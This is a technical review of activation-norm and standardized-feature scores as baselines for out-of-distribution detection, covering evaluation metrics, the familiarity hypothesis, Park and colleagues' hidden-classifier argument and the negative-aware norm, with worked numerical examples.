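# Activation Norm and Standardized Feature Magnitude as Parameter-Free Baselines for Out-of-Distribution Detection

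## The scores, and how a detector is judged

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was built to handle. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of its ten labels to any input, even a chest X-ray, and may do so with high confidence. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two cases where this does harm: a diagnostic system that misjudges a disease it has no category for, and a self-driving system that should hand control to a person when the scene is unknown. A detector scores how strange each input is so that someone can reject or check the strange ones.

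One of the easiest such scores to compute comes from the network's own intermediate values. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of these values. Each list is a vector whose length, or norm, can be measured without further training. Some researchers treat this length as a real signal of how familiar the input is, while others treat it as a nuisance to remove before measuring anything else. Researchers also use it as a baseline, a very simple score that a more elaborate detector has to beat.

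### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that the model or detector treats as normal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, which the evaluator must specify. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. It gives the example of a car photograph labeled "car", which has probability density zero under a distribution of labeled animal images.

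Benchmarks usually define OOD inputs by category. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, so a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a classifier trained on it. Zhang and colleagues also separate near-OOD sets from far-OOD sets. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are photographs of other objects, while the far-OOD sets include digits and textures, which are generally easier to detect.

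Even for images, definitions of OOD differ. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a dog category. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as OOD if it differs from the training images in content, camera settings or style. Flagging the blurry dog may therefore be correct under this definition, though it is a false alarm under the first. Language models are trained on such broad data that "unseen" is a poor criterion, so *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines OOD as different from the deployment reference, whether or not such text appeared in the pretraining data. In one of its tests, non-toxic conversations are ID and toxic ones are OOD.

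### Hidden layers and post-hoc detectors

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, computes weighted sums of its entries, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they output are called activations. For a given input, the activations of one layer form the feature vector h, which has d entries.

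The final layer of a classifier receives only the feature vector h from the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate features. It holds one weight vector for each class and takes the dot product of h with each of them to get a score per class, the logit. Yu and colleagues write each logit as the length of h, times the length of the class's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between the two. The length of h therefore affects the network's ordinary output, even when it isn't used as a detector.

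A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without changing its weights. Lu and colleagues call such detectors "training-agnostic", in contrast with methods that design training to improve detection. Post-hoc detectors appeal mostly for practical reasons, since retraining a large model takes a lot of compute and a detector that only reads activations leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The best-known post-hoc score is probably the maximum softmax probability, the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. Every post-hoc detector computes a score S(x) for an input x and flags x as OOD if S(x) reaches a threshold λ.

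### Raw, z-scored and standardized norms

The raw norm is the length of h. By default this means the L2 norm, the root of the sum of squares:

‖h‖₂ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Some researchers use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values:

‖h‖₁ = |h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_d|

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) base their analysis in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* on the L1 norm, while the earliest use they cite was of the L2 norm. The choice can change how feature vectors rank. The vector (3, 3) has an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm of 4.24, while (5, 0) has a norm of 5 under both. L1 therefore ranks (3, 3) higher, but L2 ranks (5, 0) higher because squaring gives extra weight to a few large entries.

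The z-scored norm measures the raw norm against normal data. Take a sample of ID inputs, compute their raw norms, and store the mean m and the standard deviation s:

z = (‖h‖₂ − m) / s

Only one number per input is standardized here, after the length has swallowed all the separate entries. The standardized norm does the scaling first. Every entry i of h has its own ID mean μᵢ and its own ID standard deviation σᵢ, and the length comes last:

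√( ((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((h_d − μ_d)/σ_d)² )

The standardized norm is the distance from the ID center, with each entry measured in units of its own standard deviation (a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries). A vector of zeros has a raw norm of zero but may well have a large standardized norm. Over the ID sample used to compute the statistics, the average squared standardized norm is d, the number of entries, so ID inputs typically score around √d rather than near zero. For a vector of 2,048 entries, that is about 45.

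The scores have similar names and are easy to confuse, but an example with two-entry feature vectors shows how much they can differ. Suppose the ID features have means (10, 1) and standard deviations (2, 0.1). Input A has the feature vector (10, 1.5) and input B has (14, 1).

| | Feature vector | Raw norm (L2) | Z-scored norm | Standardized norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID center | (10, 1) | 10.05 | about 0 | 0 |
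| Input A | (10, 1.5) | 10.11 | about 0.03 | 5 |
| Input B | (14, 1) | 14.04 | about 2 | 2 |

For A, the raw norm is √(100 + 2.25) = 10.11. Its first entry is average and its second is 0.5, or five standard deviations, above the mean, so the standardized norm is 5. For B, the raw norm is √(196 + 1) = 14.04. Its first entry is two standard deviations above the mean and its second is average, so the standardized norm is 2. The z-scored values are approximate because they depend on how the raw norm varies over ID data. The first entry dominates the raw norm, which therefore has a mean of roughly 10.05 and a standard deviation of roughly 2.

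If larger values count as stranger, the raw norm ranks B as stranger than A, while the standardized norm ranks A as stranger than B. Suppose also that the two entries are independent and normally distributed. Then about 2% of ID inputs have a raw norm above B's, while about 13.5% have a standardized norm above B's, so B is not unusual on the second measure. Only about four ID inputs in a million would have a standardized norm above A's. If short vectors count as strange instead, the raw norm ranks A as stranger than B, but it still does not separate A from ID inputs. A's length is almost exactly that of the average ID input, so any threshold that catches A would also reject around half of all ID inputs.

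### AUROC and FPR95

An evaluator judges a score by how well it separates inputs known to be ID from inputs known to be OOD. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, with ties counting as one half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

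With only a few scores, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose four ID inputs have norms of 8, 9, 11 and 12, three OOD inputs have norms of 10, 12 and 13, and large norms count as anomalous. There are twelve ID–OOD pairs.

- The OOD input at 10 outranks 8 and 9, which makes 2.
- The one at 12 outranks 8, 9 and 11 and ties with 12, which makes 3.5.
- The one at 13 outranks all four.

The total is 9.5 out of 12, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. If the evaluator had declared small norms anomalous, every win would have become a loss and the AUROC would be 0.21. Saghir gives the general rule that reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A.

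AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. For example, if twenty ID inputs have scores of 1 through 20, the detector must accept nineteen of them, so the threshold falls between 19 and 20. If ten OOD inputs have scores of 5.5, 15.5, 17.5, 18.5 and six values above 20, the detector accepts the first four, and FPR95 is 40%. AUROC can look much better than FPR95 on the same scores, and here it is 0.875.

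Papers use FPR95 for two different quantities. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats ID inputs as the "positive" class, as do Yu and colleagues and Park and colleagues, which gives the definition above. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Switching conventions doesn't change AUROC as long as the score's sign is flipped too, but it does change the false positive rate, which becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, the detector would have to catch all ten OOD inputs, including the one that scores 5.5, and would also flag fifteen of the twenty ID inputs. The false positive rate would then be 75% instead of 40%, even though the scores are the same.

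Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency matters a lot in deployment. Suppose a million inputs arrive, a thousand of them OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It catches 600 of the OOD inputs. It also raises about 50,000 false alarms, because the threshold is set to reject 5% of normal inputs.

### Why z-scoring leaves the ranking alone

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and z-scoring the norm does not change that order. Subtracting m from two norms keeps the larger one larger and equal norms equal, and so does dividing by s, because a standard deviation is positive. The one-sided z-scored norm (one-sided means that only one end of the scale counts as strange) therefore has exactly the same AUROC as the raw norm, on any network and any data. FPR95 does not change either, because the threshold shifts and scales with the scores. Saghir makes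 the more general point that any strictly increasing transformation of a score preserves its AUROC.

If an experiment shows a higher AUROC after one-sided z-scoring of a single layer's norm, something else changed between the two runs. Z-scoring does make the score easier to interpret. A value of 3 means three standard deviations above the in-distribution mean at any layer, while a raw norm of 14 is hard to interpret without knowing the layer's typical range.

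ID statistics can change the ranking only if they do more than shift and scale all the scores by the same amounts. The smallest such change is a two-sided score, which takes the absolute value of z so that unusually short and unusually long vectors both count as strange. In the example with seven norms, the ID mean is 10. The distances from it are 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the ID inputs and 0, 2 and 3 for the OOD inputs, and the AUROC drops from 0.79 to 7/12, or 0.58. The AUROC can also rise. If the four ID inputs stay the same and there are two OOD inputs with norms of 6 and 14, the raw norm ranks one of them below all the ID inputs and the other above them, for an AUROC of 0.5, while the two-sided score separates the groups perfectly.

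Per-entry standardization also changes the ranking, as inputs A and B showed. The remaining way to change it is to combine z-scored norms from several layers. Suppose ID norms have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 at one layer, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at another. One input has norms of 102 and 3, and a second has 110 and 1. The raw norms sum to 105 and 111, so the second input ranks as more anomalous. The z-scored norms sum to 4.2 and 1, which reverses the order, because ordinary variation at the large layer no longer hides the jump from 1 to 3 at the small one. Z-scoring doesn't change the ranking within either layer, only how much each layer contributes to the sum.

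### What "zero-parameter" leaves open

All three norms are zero-parameter in the sense that they have no trained weights. But turning a norm into a detector still requires several decisions, so two people who both report "the feature norm" may have computed quite different things.

Using a norm as a score requires choosing a layer. Yu and colleagues found that norms from the last block of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 separated ID from OOD images poorly, and that norms from the block before it separated them much better. To choose the block without OOD data, they cut training images into a three-by-three grid, shuffle the pieces, and pick the block where the original images have the largest norms relative to the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues use the last hidden layer because detection improved with depth in their experiments.

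Pooling over positions is a less visible choice, and it may appear only in a paper's code. A hidden layer of an image network outputs a grid of vectors. A late block of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has 2,048 channels with 7 × 7 positions each, and a score has to combine those 49 positions somehow. In a channel with four positions, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same average, 1, but their maxima are 4 and 1 and their L2 norms are 4 and 2. Averaging over positions before taking the norm therefore loses a difference that taking the norm first would preserve. Yu and colleagues set negative values to zero, take the L2 norm over positions within each channel, and then average over channels, so their "norm" is a mean of norms. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a post-hoc detection method for image classifiers, reports a larger gap between ID and OOD images with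 the channel maximum, or with the mean plus the standard deviation, than with the mean alone. In a language model, the positions are tokens, the word pieces that the model reads, and a score can average over them or use only the last.

An evaluator must also decide whether large or small values count as anomalous, at least for the raw norm. The standardized norm measures distance from normal data, so large values are the natural candidates. The raw norm has no such natural direction. Most work on image classifiers flags short vectors, but that pattern does not hold everywhere. Saghir argues that the direction is part of the detector and must be fixed in advance. Choosing it with labeled validation examples makes the method semi-supervised. If the evaluator chooses it with the test labels, the AUROC measures how separable the two groups are and can never fall below 0.5, even for a detector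 that would rank everything backward in use. For a distance score on language-model activations, choosing the direction on validation labels raised Saghir's average AUROC over four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, with no change to the features.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which may be why the choice of threshold gets little attention. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data requires a sample of that data, and the acceptance rate holds only as long as incoming normal data resemble the sample. It also matters which data an experimenter uses to make the other choices. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier methods set their adjustable values on the OOD test data and so reported overoptimistic results; their benchmark supplies separate validation sets that share no categories with the test sets. A norm has fewer values to adjust than most detectors, but trying every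 layer in both directions and reporting the best combination is still tuning.

Before a threshold is set, the raw norm needs no stored statistics, the z-scored norm needs two numbers, and the standardized norm needs two per entry, or 4,096 for a vector of 2,048 entries. Like trained weights, these statistics come from data, and a different ID sample gives different values. Saghir estimates his from only 200 to 250 reference texts per task. The formula would divide by zero for entries that never vary in the ID sample, so Saghir sets their standard deviation to one. A method labeled "hyperparameter-free" may still store statistics. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply that label to a method that replaces an input's sorted activation magnitudes with a fixed profile taken from ID data. The label is fair because nothing needs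 tuning, but the method still has to store the profile. Park and colleagues mark separately whether a detector works without tuned settings, without class labels, and without a stored bank of ID examples. Their own variant of the norm, which divides the L1 norm by the number of active entries, meets all three conditions. The standardized norm also meets them, but someone must still choose which data count as normal and compute the statistics from them before it can score an input.

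## The view that familiar inputs have larger norms

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers working on image classifiers argued that the length of a feature vector measures how familiar an input is, because a network produces longer vectors for the kinds of input it was trained on than for other inputs. Work published in 2025 suggests that this pattern is common in certain classifiers but does not hold in general, though most norm-based detectors still rely on it.

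### Early observations

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave its last feature vector only two entries, so that each image could be plotted as a point on a plane. They then tested the network on handwritten characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, which it had never seen. The characters often had smaller feature norms than the digits, which placed them closer to the origin. However, the two groups overlapped considerably, and the network gave most of the characters a high probability of being some digit.

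Dhamija and colleagues trained networks to widen the gap in vector length between known and unknown inputs. Their first loss function pushes the classifier toward equal probabilities on a set of background images. It shortened the vectors of unknown inputs, but a modest overlap often remained. They found this unsurprising because the loss doesn't force known inputs to have long vectors or unknown inputs to have short ones. Their second loss, Objectosphere, penalizes known images whose vectors fall below a set length and pushes the vectors of background images toward zero.

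Face recognition shows a similar pattern. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) compares people enrolled in a system with strangers. The lengths of the feature vectors from a standard face network overlapped considerably between the two groups. Some overlap remained after extra training with the ordinary softmax loss, and the Objectosphere loss reduced it. The lengths also varied with image quality, with one collection of face photographs producing long vectors and another producing short ones. A short vector could therefore come from a poor photograph of an enrolled person. Park and colleagues cite researchers who used the norm as a quality score for face images, and others who used it to distinguish people from the background in a scene, before anyone had much of an explanation for why it was useful.

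### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers one explanation of why detectors based on logits worked better than outlier detection at spotting objects from categories absent from training. It proposes that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

During training, the network develops features that help distinguish its classes. A picture of a known object activates more of these features than a picture of something else. The highest logit is a weighted sum of the features, so it tends to be smaller for the unfamiliar picture. The feature vector should also have a smaller norm, because fewer features are active.

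Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and held out ten other classes as novel. They then counted how many features exceeded each threshold θ from 0 to 5. Novel images systematically activated fewer features than known ones.

The number of entries above a threshold is closely tied to the norm, although the original discussion of this count concerned logits. For non-negative features, the area under the curve of this count against the threshold is exactly the L1 norm. Take the vector (3, 1, 0). Two entries exceed any threshold between 0 and 1, and one entry exceeds any threshold between 1 and 3, so the area is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, the sum of the entries. If the average curve for novel images lies below the one for familiar images, their average L1 norm is smaller.

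The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested:

- **The highest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance as a score,** because a logit weights features by their relevance to a class, while the Mahalanobis distance weights them only by how they vary and covary. On five data sets the highest logit had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.88, against 0.45 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance.
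- **Hiding a known object should make it look novel.** On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the AUROC for known against novel objects was 0.67. When the experimenters blurred the known objects, it fell to 0.54.
- **Training on extra classes should help,** because it gives the network richer features. Adding 80 more CIFAR-100 classes to the ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten original logits.

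All three predictions held, but the first, about logits, supports the norm only indirectly. Dietterich and Guyer attribute the highest logit's success to its use, for each class, of only the features relevant to that class. The L1 norm sums all features with equal weight, regardless of class. The feature counts are therefore better evidence for the norm.

The hypothesis also implies that familiarity scores will miss some kinds of novelty. If a photograph shows a known object next to a novel one, the known object activates its usual features and the score misses the novel one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which still relies on their account of small logits, computes logits for separate boxes within an image. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a harder case, in which an input is anomalous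 because of a feature that the network never learned to represent. A detector that relies only on familiar features will consistently miss such an anomaly. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens became virtually blind to contours perpendicular to the lines they had seen.

### How a classifier's confidence contains the norm

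The product form of the logit, which Yu and colleagues use, shows the norm explicitly:

logit for class k = ‖wₖ‖₂ × ‖h‖₂ × cos θₖ

Here wₖ is the weight vector of class k and θₖ is the angle between wₖ and h. Many networks also add a constant bias, which the formula leaves out. Only the cosine depends on the direction of h. If h doubles in length without changing direction, every logit doubles.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so lengthening h makes the probabilities more extreme. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67. Doubling the length of h makes the logits 4, 2 and 0 and raises that probability to 0.87, while halving the length lowers it to 0.51. Neither change affects the ranking of the classes. At length zero, all the logits are zero and each class gets a probability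 of one third. A detector that thresholds the top probability therefore already uses the norm, combined with information about direction.

This suggests why training might lengthen the vectors of familiar inputs. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the correct class has the highest logit, the network can reduce the loss further by making h longer. Park and colleagues attribute an argument of this kind to an earlier paper by Vaze and colleagues and object that it isn't general. When they trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the overall feature norm fell during training, yet ID and OOD images remained clearly separated. Detection depends on the difference between the two groups' norms, which can grow even while both norms shrink.

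Low confidence also does not imply a large distance from the norms of familiar inputs, since an input can leave the classifier quite unsure and still have a large norm. Dhamija and colleagues prove that a zero feature vector gives equal probabilities in a network without biases, but they point out that other vectors may do so too. Because the weights are fixed, a short vector must have small logits, but a long vector may have them as well, since any part of h at right angles to all the class weight vectors has no effect on the logits. In a layer of 512 entries feeding ten classes, the weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, which leaves at least 502 in which a vector can change without affecting the output.

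### The classifier hidden in a layer

Park and colleagues tried to connect the norm to confidence more closely. They argue that the L1 norm of a hidden layer is the confidence of a classifier that nobody explicitly trained but that can be obtained from the network's weights.

The first is to write the rest of the network as a single matrix. For a given input, each ReLU unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero, so it acts as a switch. Once the input x is fixed, so are all the switches, and everything between the chosen hidden layer and the logits becomes a chain of matrix multiplications. Multiplying them out gives

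logits = C(x) h

where C(x) has one row per class and one column per entry of h. The matrix depends on the input because different inputs set the switches differently. For the last hidden layer there are no switches left to pass, so C is just the output weight matrix and is the same for every input.

The second step keeps only the signs of the entries in C(x), replacing every positive number with +1 and every other number with −1. The result is B(x). The product B(x)h again gives one number per class, and Park and colleagues call this the hidden classifier. Each of its logits is the sum of some entries of h minus the sum of the others.

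The third step is to compare these logits with the norm. Each hidden logit is the sum of the entries of h with a plus or minus sign applied to each, so it cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values, which is the L1 norm. A hidden logit equals the norm when its row of signs matches the signs of h, with zero counted as negative. For example, if h is (3, 1, 0, 2), the row (+, +, −, +) gives a logit of 3 + 1 − 0 + 2 = 6, which equals the L1 norm of h.

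| Row of signs in B(x) | Hidden logit | Gap to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −1, +1) | 3 + 1 − 0 + 2 = 6 | 0 |
| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | 3 − 1 − 0 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = −2 | 8 |

The theorem concludes that if training aligns the row for the correct class with h, the L1 norm converges to the highest logit of the hidden classifier. For imperfect alignment Park and colleagues give an error bound. Writing bₖ for the row of class k,

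0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − bₖ·h ≤ (largest |hᵢ|) × (sum over i of |sign(hᵢ) − bₖᵢ|)

Each mismatched sign adds 2 to the last sum. The second row of the table has one mismatch and its largest entry is 3, so the bound is 6, while the true gap is 2.

The bound can be too loose to be informative in a realistic layer. For example, if a layer has 512 units and their average activation is one fifth of the largest, the L1 norm is about 102 times the largest activation. If the signs disagree on 52 units, about a tenth of them, the bound is 104 times the largest activation, which is more than the norm. The theorem would then allow a hidden logit of zero.

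Much therefore depends on the alignment condition, which requires the correct class's row to agree in sign with h at every entry, and the sign rows of all the other classes to point more than 90 degrees away from h. This is hard to satisfy at the last hidden layer. The row for "dog" is the same for every image there, so perfect agreement would mean that all pictures of dogs activate exactly the same units. The norm can equal the hidden logit under a somewhat weaker condition if the features are ReLU outputs. Zero entries add nothing, so it is enough that no active unit is paired with a −1 in the correct class's row. In either case, the theorem assumes the alignment and doesn't prove that training produces it.

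Park and colleagues looked for the alignment in a plain network with five hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. Over 200 passes through the data, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, the number of sign mismatches fell, and the gap between the norm and the highest hidden logit shrank. This is decent evidence for a tendency toward alignment. They note that the mismatches and the gap need not move together exactly, because matching signs are sufficient but not necessary for a small gap.

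The main derivation leaves out biases. An appendix adds them back as a separate term and argues that the result still holds as long as the network doesn't rely on the biases to classify. A second appendix covers networks that compare only the directions of vectors, which the paper's experiments use. These networks scale the final output vector to length one before comparing it with the class weights, so lengthening the hidden vector h doesn't change the output, apart from the effect of biases. Since the norm still separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the direct incentive to lengthen h cannot be the whole explanation.

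The theorem also covers only the L1 norm, not the L2 norm that Dhamija and colleagues used. To extend the result, Park and colleagues use a standard inequality, which states that the L1 norm of a vector with d entries is at least its L2 norm and at most √d times its L2 norm. They conclude that different norms work by similar mechanisms, though they expect detection performance to vary. The inequality is too weak to extend the theorem to the L2 norm, because two vectors with 512 entries and the same L2 norm can have L1 norms that differ by a factor of as much as 22.6.

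### The step to unfamiliar inputs

Everything up to this point concerns inputs the network was trained to classify. To explain OOD detection, Park and colleagues also need unfamiliar inputs to have smaller norms, which they derive from a chain of inequalities:

‖h_OOD‖₁ ≤ top hidden logit for the OOD input + error term < top hidden logit for the ID input ≤ ‖h_ID‖₁

The first and last inequalities follow from the theorem. The middle one assumes that the hidden classifier is less confident on the OOD input than on any ID input, by a margin larger than the error term. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the hidden classifier's confidence is supposed to be what the norm measures. The error term also grows with the number of mismatched signs, and training gives no reason to expect matching signs on inputs from outside the training distribution. The required margin is therefore likely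 to be largest for OOD inputs, which are the ones the argument is meant to cover.

To support the assumption, Park and colleagues cite others' theoretical work showing that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs under certain regularity conditions. They do not prove that the hidden classifier meets those conditions, but they do test the assumption directly. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they used the hidden classifier's top logit as a detection score and got an average AUROC of 0.942 over five OOD sets, compared with 0.924 for the L1 norm. So on this benchmark the hidden classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images. The logit's small advantage over the norm may come from mismatched signs, which lower an OOD image's hidden logit without changing its norm.

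But classifiers aren't always less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and if the norm is a form of classifier confidence, it should fail when they aren't. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a novel category for a similar one from its training data. A bird species missing from the training set, for instance, would activate most of the features that other birds do. Park and colleagues found that their improved version of the norm did worse than distance-based scores on images of textures, which they attribute to the overconfidence of classifiers on inputs far from the training data. In one of their tests on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the plain L1 norm had an average AUROC of only 0.58.

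### Five ways of labeling the same images

The theorem makes no assumption about what the classes mean. It should hold for arbitrary labels as long as the network learns to tell them apart. To see what kind of learning the norm depends on, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 images under five labeling schemes:

- the true classes, such as airplane and dog;
- a separate class for every image;
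- a separate class for every image, with augmentation, so that randomly altered copies of one image share a class;
- a random choice between two labels for each image;
- a single label for all images.

After training, they measured how well the L1 norm of the last hidden layer separated ID images from six OOD sets, which included other photographs, house numbers and textures. For the ID images, they first used the CIFAR-10 images from training and then held-out CIFAR-10 test images.

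| Labels | Separates OOD images from training images | Separation carries over to test images |
|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| One class per image | Yes | No |
| One class per image, with augmentation | Yes | Yes |
| Random labels | Yes | No |
| A single label | No | Nothing to carry over |

A network trained on random labels can only memorize them, because they contain no information about the content of the images. Its norm still separated the memorized images from OOD ones, so the separation came from learning to distinguish images, whatever the basis for the distinction. When every training image had the same label, the network had nothing to distinguish. Its pattern of active and inactive units became nearly the same for every image, and the norm stopped working as a detector.

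A practical detector has to work on test images. One that flags every new photograph of a dog because it wasn't in the training set is useless, and the networks with random labels and with one class per image would do roughly that. The separation carried over to test images only when images with the same label had something in common, either because they showed the same kind of object or because they were altered copies of one photograph. "Familiar" can therefore mean either that the network has memorized the image or that it has learned that kind of image, and which of these a large norm indicates depends on the network. An experimenter who measures ID norms only on training images cannot tell which applies.

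The success of augmentation without true classes also shows that the norm works without human labels. Park and colleagues say the experiment confirms that the effect doesn't depend on the type of class, and it is good evidence for that on small photographs with one architecture. But the experiment shows only when OOD images have smaller norms, not why their hidden confidence should be low, so it doesn't fill the gap in the theorem.

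Park and colleagues also relate detection to the entropy of activation, which measures how evenly a unit's on and off states are split across images. If a unit is active for a share p of ID images, its entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.69 for a unit active on half the images and is only 0.20 for one active on 5%. Over the course of training, the average entropy and the norm's AUROC were strongly correlated in the four networks trained to distinguish between images, but the single-label network showed no consistent correlation. The measurements come from successive stages of training, and both quantities may simply rise as the network learns, so the correlation alone doesn't show that higher entropy improves detection.

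### The mean of the feature entries

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came to the same signal from a different starting point. They noticed that the average entry of the penultimate feature vector is typically larger for ID images than for OOD images, and they used this average to strengthen an existing detector. Their quantity is

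Z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d) / d

In the networks studied, the features come out of a ReLU and are never negative. Each entry therefore equals its absolute value, so the mean, Z, is the L1 norm divided by d. As with z-scoring, dividing every score by the same number does not change their ranking, so the mean and the L1 norm must have identical AUROC and FPR95 on the same features.

The published results are consistent with this equivalence. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the same four OOD collections, Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 87.08% for the mean alone, and Park and colleagues report 87.09% for the L1 norm of the pooled features. The two papers therefore count as a single piece of evidence here, although it is reassuring that separate groups got nearly the same figure. The equivalence does not hold when features can be negative, since the vector (3, −3) has a mean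 of zero but an L1 norm of 6.

Guan and colleagues explain the gap by looking at the values just before the ReLU. These values are skewed, with a long right tail, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. For the OOD sets, they fit a skewed normal distribution to each entry, calculate the entry's expected value after the ReLU, and add up the results over all entries. For ImageNet, they average the actual activations over the training images.

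| Images | Expected sum of the feature entries |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 862 |
| Places (scenes) | 759 |
| Textures | 751 |
| SUN (scenes) | 722 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 644 |

The OOD sums are 12% to 25% lower, even though Guan and colleagues chose the skewness to overestimate them. The analysis attributes the difference in means to a difference in the distributions of the individual entries, but it doesn't explain why training produces that difference. The ID figure also comes from training images, which the labeling experiment shows can have large norms merely because the network has memorized them. The detection results avoid this problem because they use held-out ImageNet images.

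Guan and colleagues also expected better-trained features to widen the gap. They trained networks for up to 600 passes through the data instead of 200, with stronger augmentation. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their detector's average AUROC rose from 0.932 to 0.968. But the detector multiplies a term based on the mean by a score computed from the logits, and longer training may well have improved the logits too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the norm's contribution.

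On CIFAR-10, a wide network with many feature entries gained less from the mean than they had hoped. They suggest that with only ten classes and plenty of dimensions, the network can separate the classes by angle alone, without lengthening its vectors much, but that with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 it has to increase the norms as well. This fits the product form of the logit, in which training can raise the correct logit through either the cosine or the length. It also fits an observation by Dietterich and Guyer, whose network had an average activation of 0.34 when trained on ten classes and 0.51 when trained on ninety. If the suggestion is right, the gap in norm between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on how hard the classification task is for the network, and on an easy task familiar inputs may have hardly any extra length.

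## How well the norm detects unfamiliar images, and what improves it

In experiments on image classifiers, published in 2023 and 2024, the feature norm ranged from useless to about as good as the best detectors of the time. Much of the difference came from which layer was used and how the network was trained. Some researchers improved detection by combining the norm with information it leaves out, while others changed the training to make the norm itself more informative.

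### Dividing by the number of active units

Park and colleagues found both extremes in one network. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar vectors. They took the L1 norm of the hidden layer in its projection head, a few extra layers added on top of the main network during training. Their OOD images were photographs of plants, two collections of scenes, and textures.

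The norm alone had an average AUROC of 0.580. Its FPR95 was 95.2%, which is no better than a random score, since a random score that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of OOD ones. Park and colleagues then divided the norm by the number of active units, which gives the negative-aware norm:

NAN(h) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of entries above zero. The average AUROC rose to 0.923 and FPR95 fell to 31.6%.

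The idea of counting inactive units comes from interpreting the norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier. For a familiar image, training raises the values of some units and lowers others, but a ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Units pushed below zero therefore add nothing to the L1 norm, so the norm reflects only half of what the network learned. Counting the inactive units recovers some of the missing information.

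For example, a vector with two units at 3 and a vector with six units at 1 both have an L1 norm of 6. Their negative-aware norms are 3 and 1, because this score is the average value of the active units. If familiar images activate a few units strongly and unfamiliar images activate many units weakly, their L1 norms can be equal even though their averages differ. Park and colleagues counted the active units and found that familiar images did have fewer than unfamiliar ones.

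They ran the same comparison on average-pooled features.

| ID data | Layer | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Hidden layer of projection head | 0.580 | 0.923 |
| ImageNet | Pooled features | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hidden layer of projection head | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pooled features | 0.933 | 0.936 |

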